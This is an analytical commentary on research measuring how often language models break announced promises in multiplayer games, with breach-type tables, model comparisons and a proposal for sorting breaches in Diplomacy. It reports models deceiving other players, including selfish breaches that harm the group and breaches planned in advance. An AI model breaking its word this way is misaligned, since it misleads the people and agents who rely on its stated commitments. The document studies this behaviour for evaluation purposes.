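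The researchers supplied the models' promises. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. They went through the possible combinations of announcements for groups of three to five players, so every model had the same opportunities to break its word. They asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

They then compared the model's payoff and the group's welfare with what each would have been if the model had done what it announced, assuming all the others did what they announced. Each game has its own measure of group welfare, such as whether anybody volunteered.

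| Type of broken promise | Effect on the player | Effect on the group | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | No better off | 19.3% |

Overall, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The percentages in the table don't add up to 100% because each is a share of the situations where that type of breach was possible. In some games a selfish breach was impossible, and in others a win-win breach was.

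"Win-win" overstates the benefit of these breaches, since nobody else has to gain. The abstract of the version for the machine-learning conference ICLR, also titled *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, uses "strategic" instead, which fits better.

The results show how much an overall rate can hide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B both broke 56.6% of their promises, but averaging their results over the three group sizes gives different mixtures:

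| Share of all situations | Win-win | Selfish | Altruistic | Sabotaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 14% | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21% | 22% | 3% | 10% |

Qwen3-235B more often gained at the group's expense, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often made choices that helped neither itself nor the group.

The overall rate is weak evidence about how models treat their own promises, because the prompt told them to maximise their own outcome and many of the assigned announcements were foolish. In one game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the group's lowest effort minus twice their own. If the researchers assign a model an announcement of 5 when everyone else has announced 0, the model would lose 10 by keeping its word and help nobody. Dropping to 0 therefore counts as a win-win breach, but no sensible player would have made that promise. Shi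 and colleagues expect that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too, which may be true, but this experiment can't show how often.

The average also gives small samples a lot of weight. With three players, the volunteering game has only six distinct situations, so one changed answer moves a model's rate by 17 percentage points, yet that game counts for a sixth of the model's average. The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current ones.

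Shi and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to assess the reasons that models gave for 20,428 broken promises. For most models, more than half of these reasons showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise, and the researchers conclude that pursuing payoffs without reflection is a bigger problem than deliberate deception. But the models were asked only for "brief reasoning", so a model could have noticed that it was breaking a promise and not mentioned it.

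In *When Agents Lie*, models chose their own announcements and had usually planned their breaches in advance, but GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaches in the volunteering game. Whether a broken promise looks deliberate depends on the game and on whether anyone asked the model for its plan beforehand.

The repeated games also show that a broken announcement can come with a good result for everyone. In a game where diners split the bill equally, groups of Llama-4-Maverick agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, and groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7%. The Llama agents announced expensive dishes but ordered cheap ones, and earned an average of 2.99 each, just under the 3 that each agent earns when the whole group orders cheap dishes. The GPT agents ordered expensive dishes and earned 2.00. An average over rounds can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first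 round of this game but only 6% in the second, after seeing the results.

### Sorting breaches when an adjudicator decides the result

The same sorting works in Diplomacy if the adjudicator replaces the payoff formula and a value function estimates what each position is worth. The effect on the promisee should also replace the effect on the group. It is more informative because one player's gain is usually another's loss, so a measure of everyone's welfare would hardly change. Here are four ways Germany could fail to give France the promised support into Belgium.

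| | France does not lose | France loses |
|---|---|---|
| Germany gains | Ruhr helps to defend Munich, and France takes Belgium anyway because England stays out | Ruhr helps to defend Munich, and France bounces against England |
| Germany does not gain | Ruhr holds so that France bounces and stays in Burgundy, which blocks an Italian attack France had not seen | Ruhr supports Picardy by mistake, and France bounces against England |

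The top-left case is the closest to a win-win breach, and its broken promise was not pivotal. The bottom-right case would count as sabotage in the simpler games, where a chosen action always takes effect. But Diplomacy players make mistakes in writing orders, so a checker should set aside invalid attempts and known slips before inferring motives.

The assumption that everyone else keeps their word also needs changing because, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, it can make a gamble look like sabotage. A model that announces it will volunteer and then doesn't may have acted on the chance that somebody else would, even if nobody had said so. In Diplomacy, the checker should measure harm using the other players' actual orders, which are available. To judge what Germany was trying to achieve, it should use the orders Germany had reason to expect when writing its own. If England had told Germany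 that it would stay out of Belgium, Germany may have thought that France didn't need the support.

Counting how often a player could gain by breaking a promise is perhaps the most useful part of the method to borrow. For each of the 100 promises, a program could try the promiser's other possible orders and estimate whether breaking the promise would have helped. Suppose it would have helped in 40 cases, and those cases included 20 of the 22 promises that the player didn't try to keep. The player then broke its word half the time when it had something to gain and 3% of the time when it didn't. Another player could have the same overall rate of 22% but have had something to gain in 90 cases, which would make it a much safer ally when betrayal would help it.
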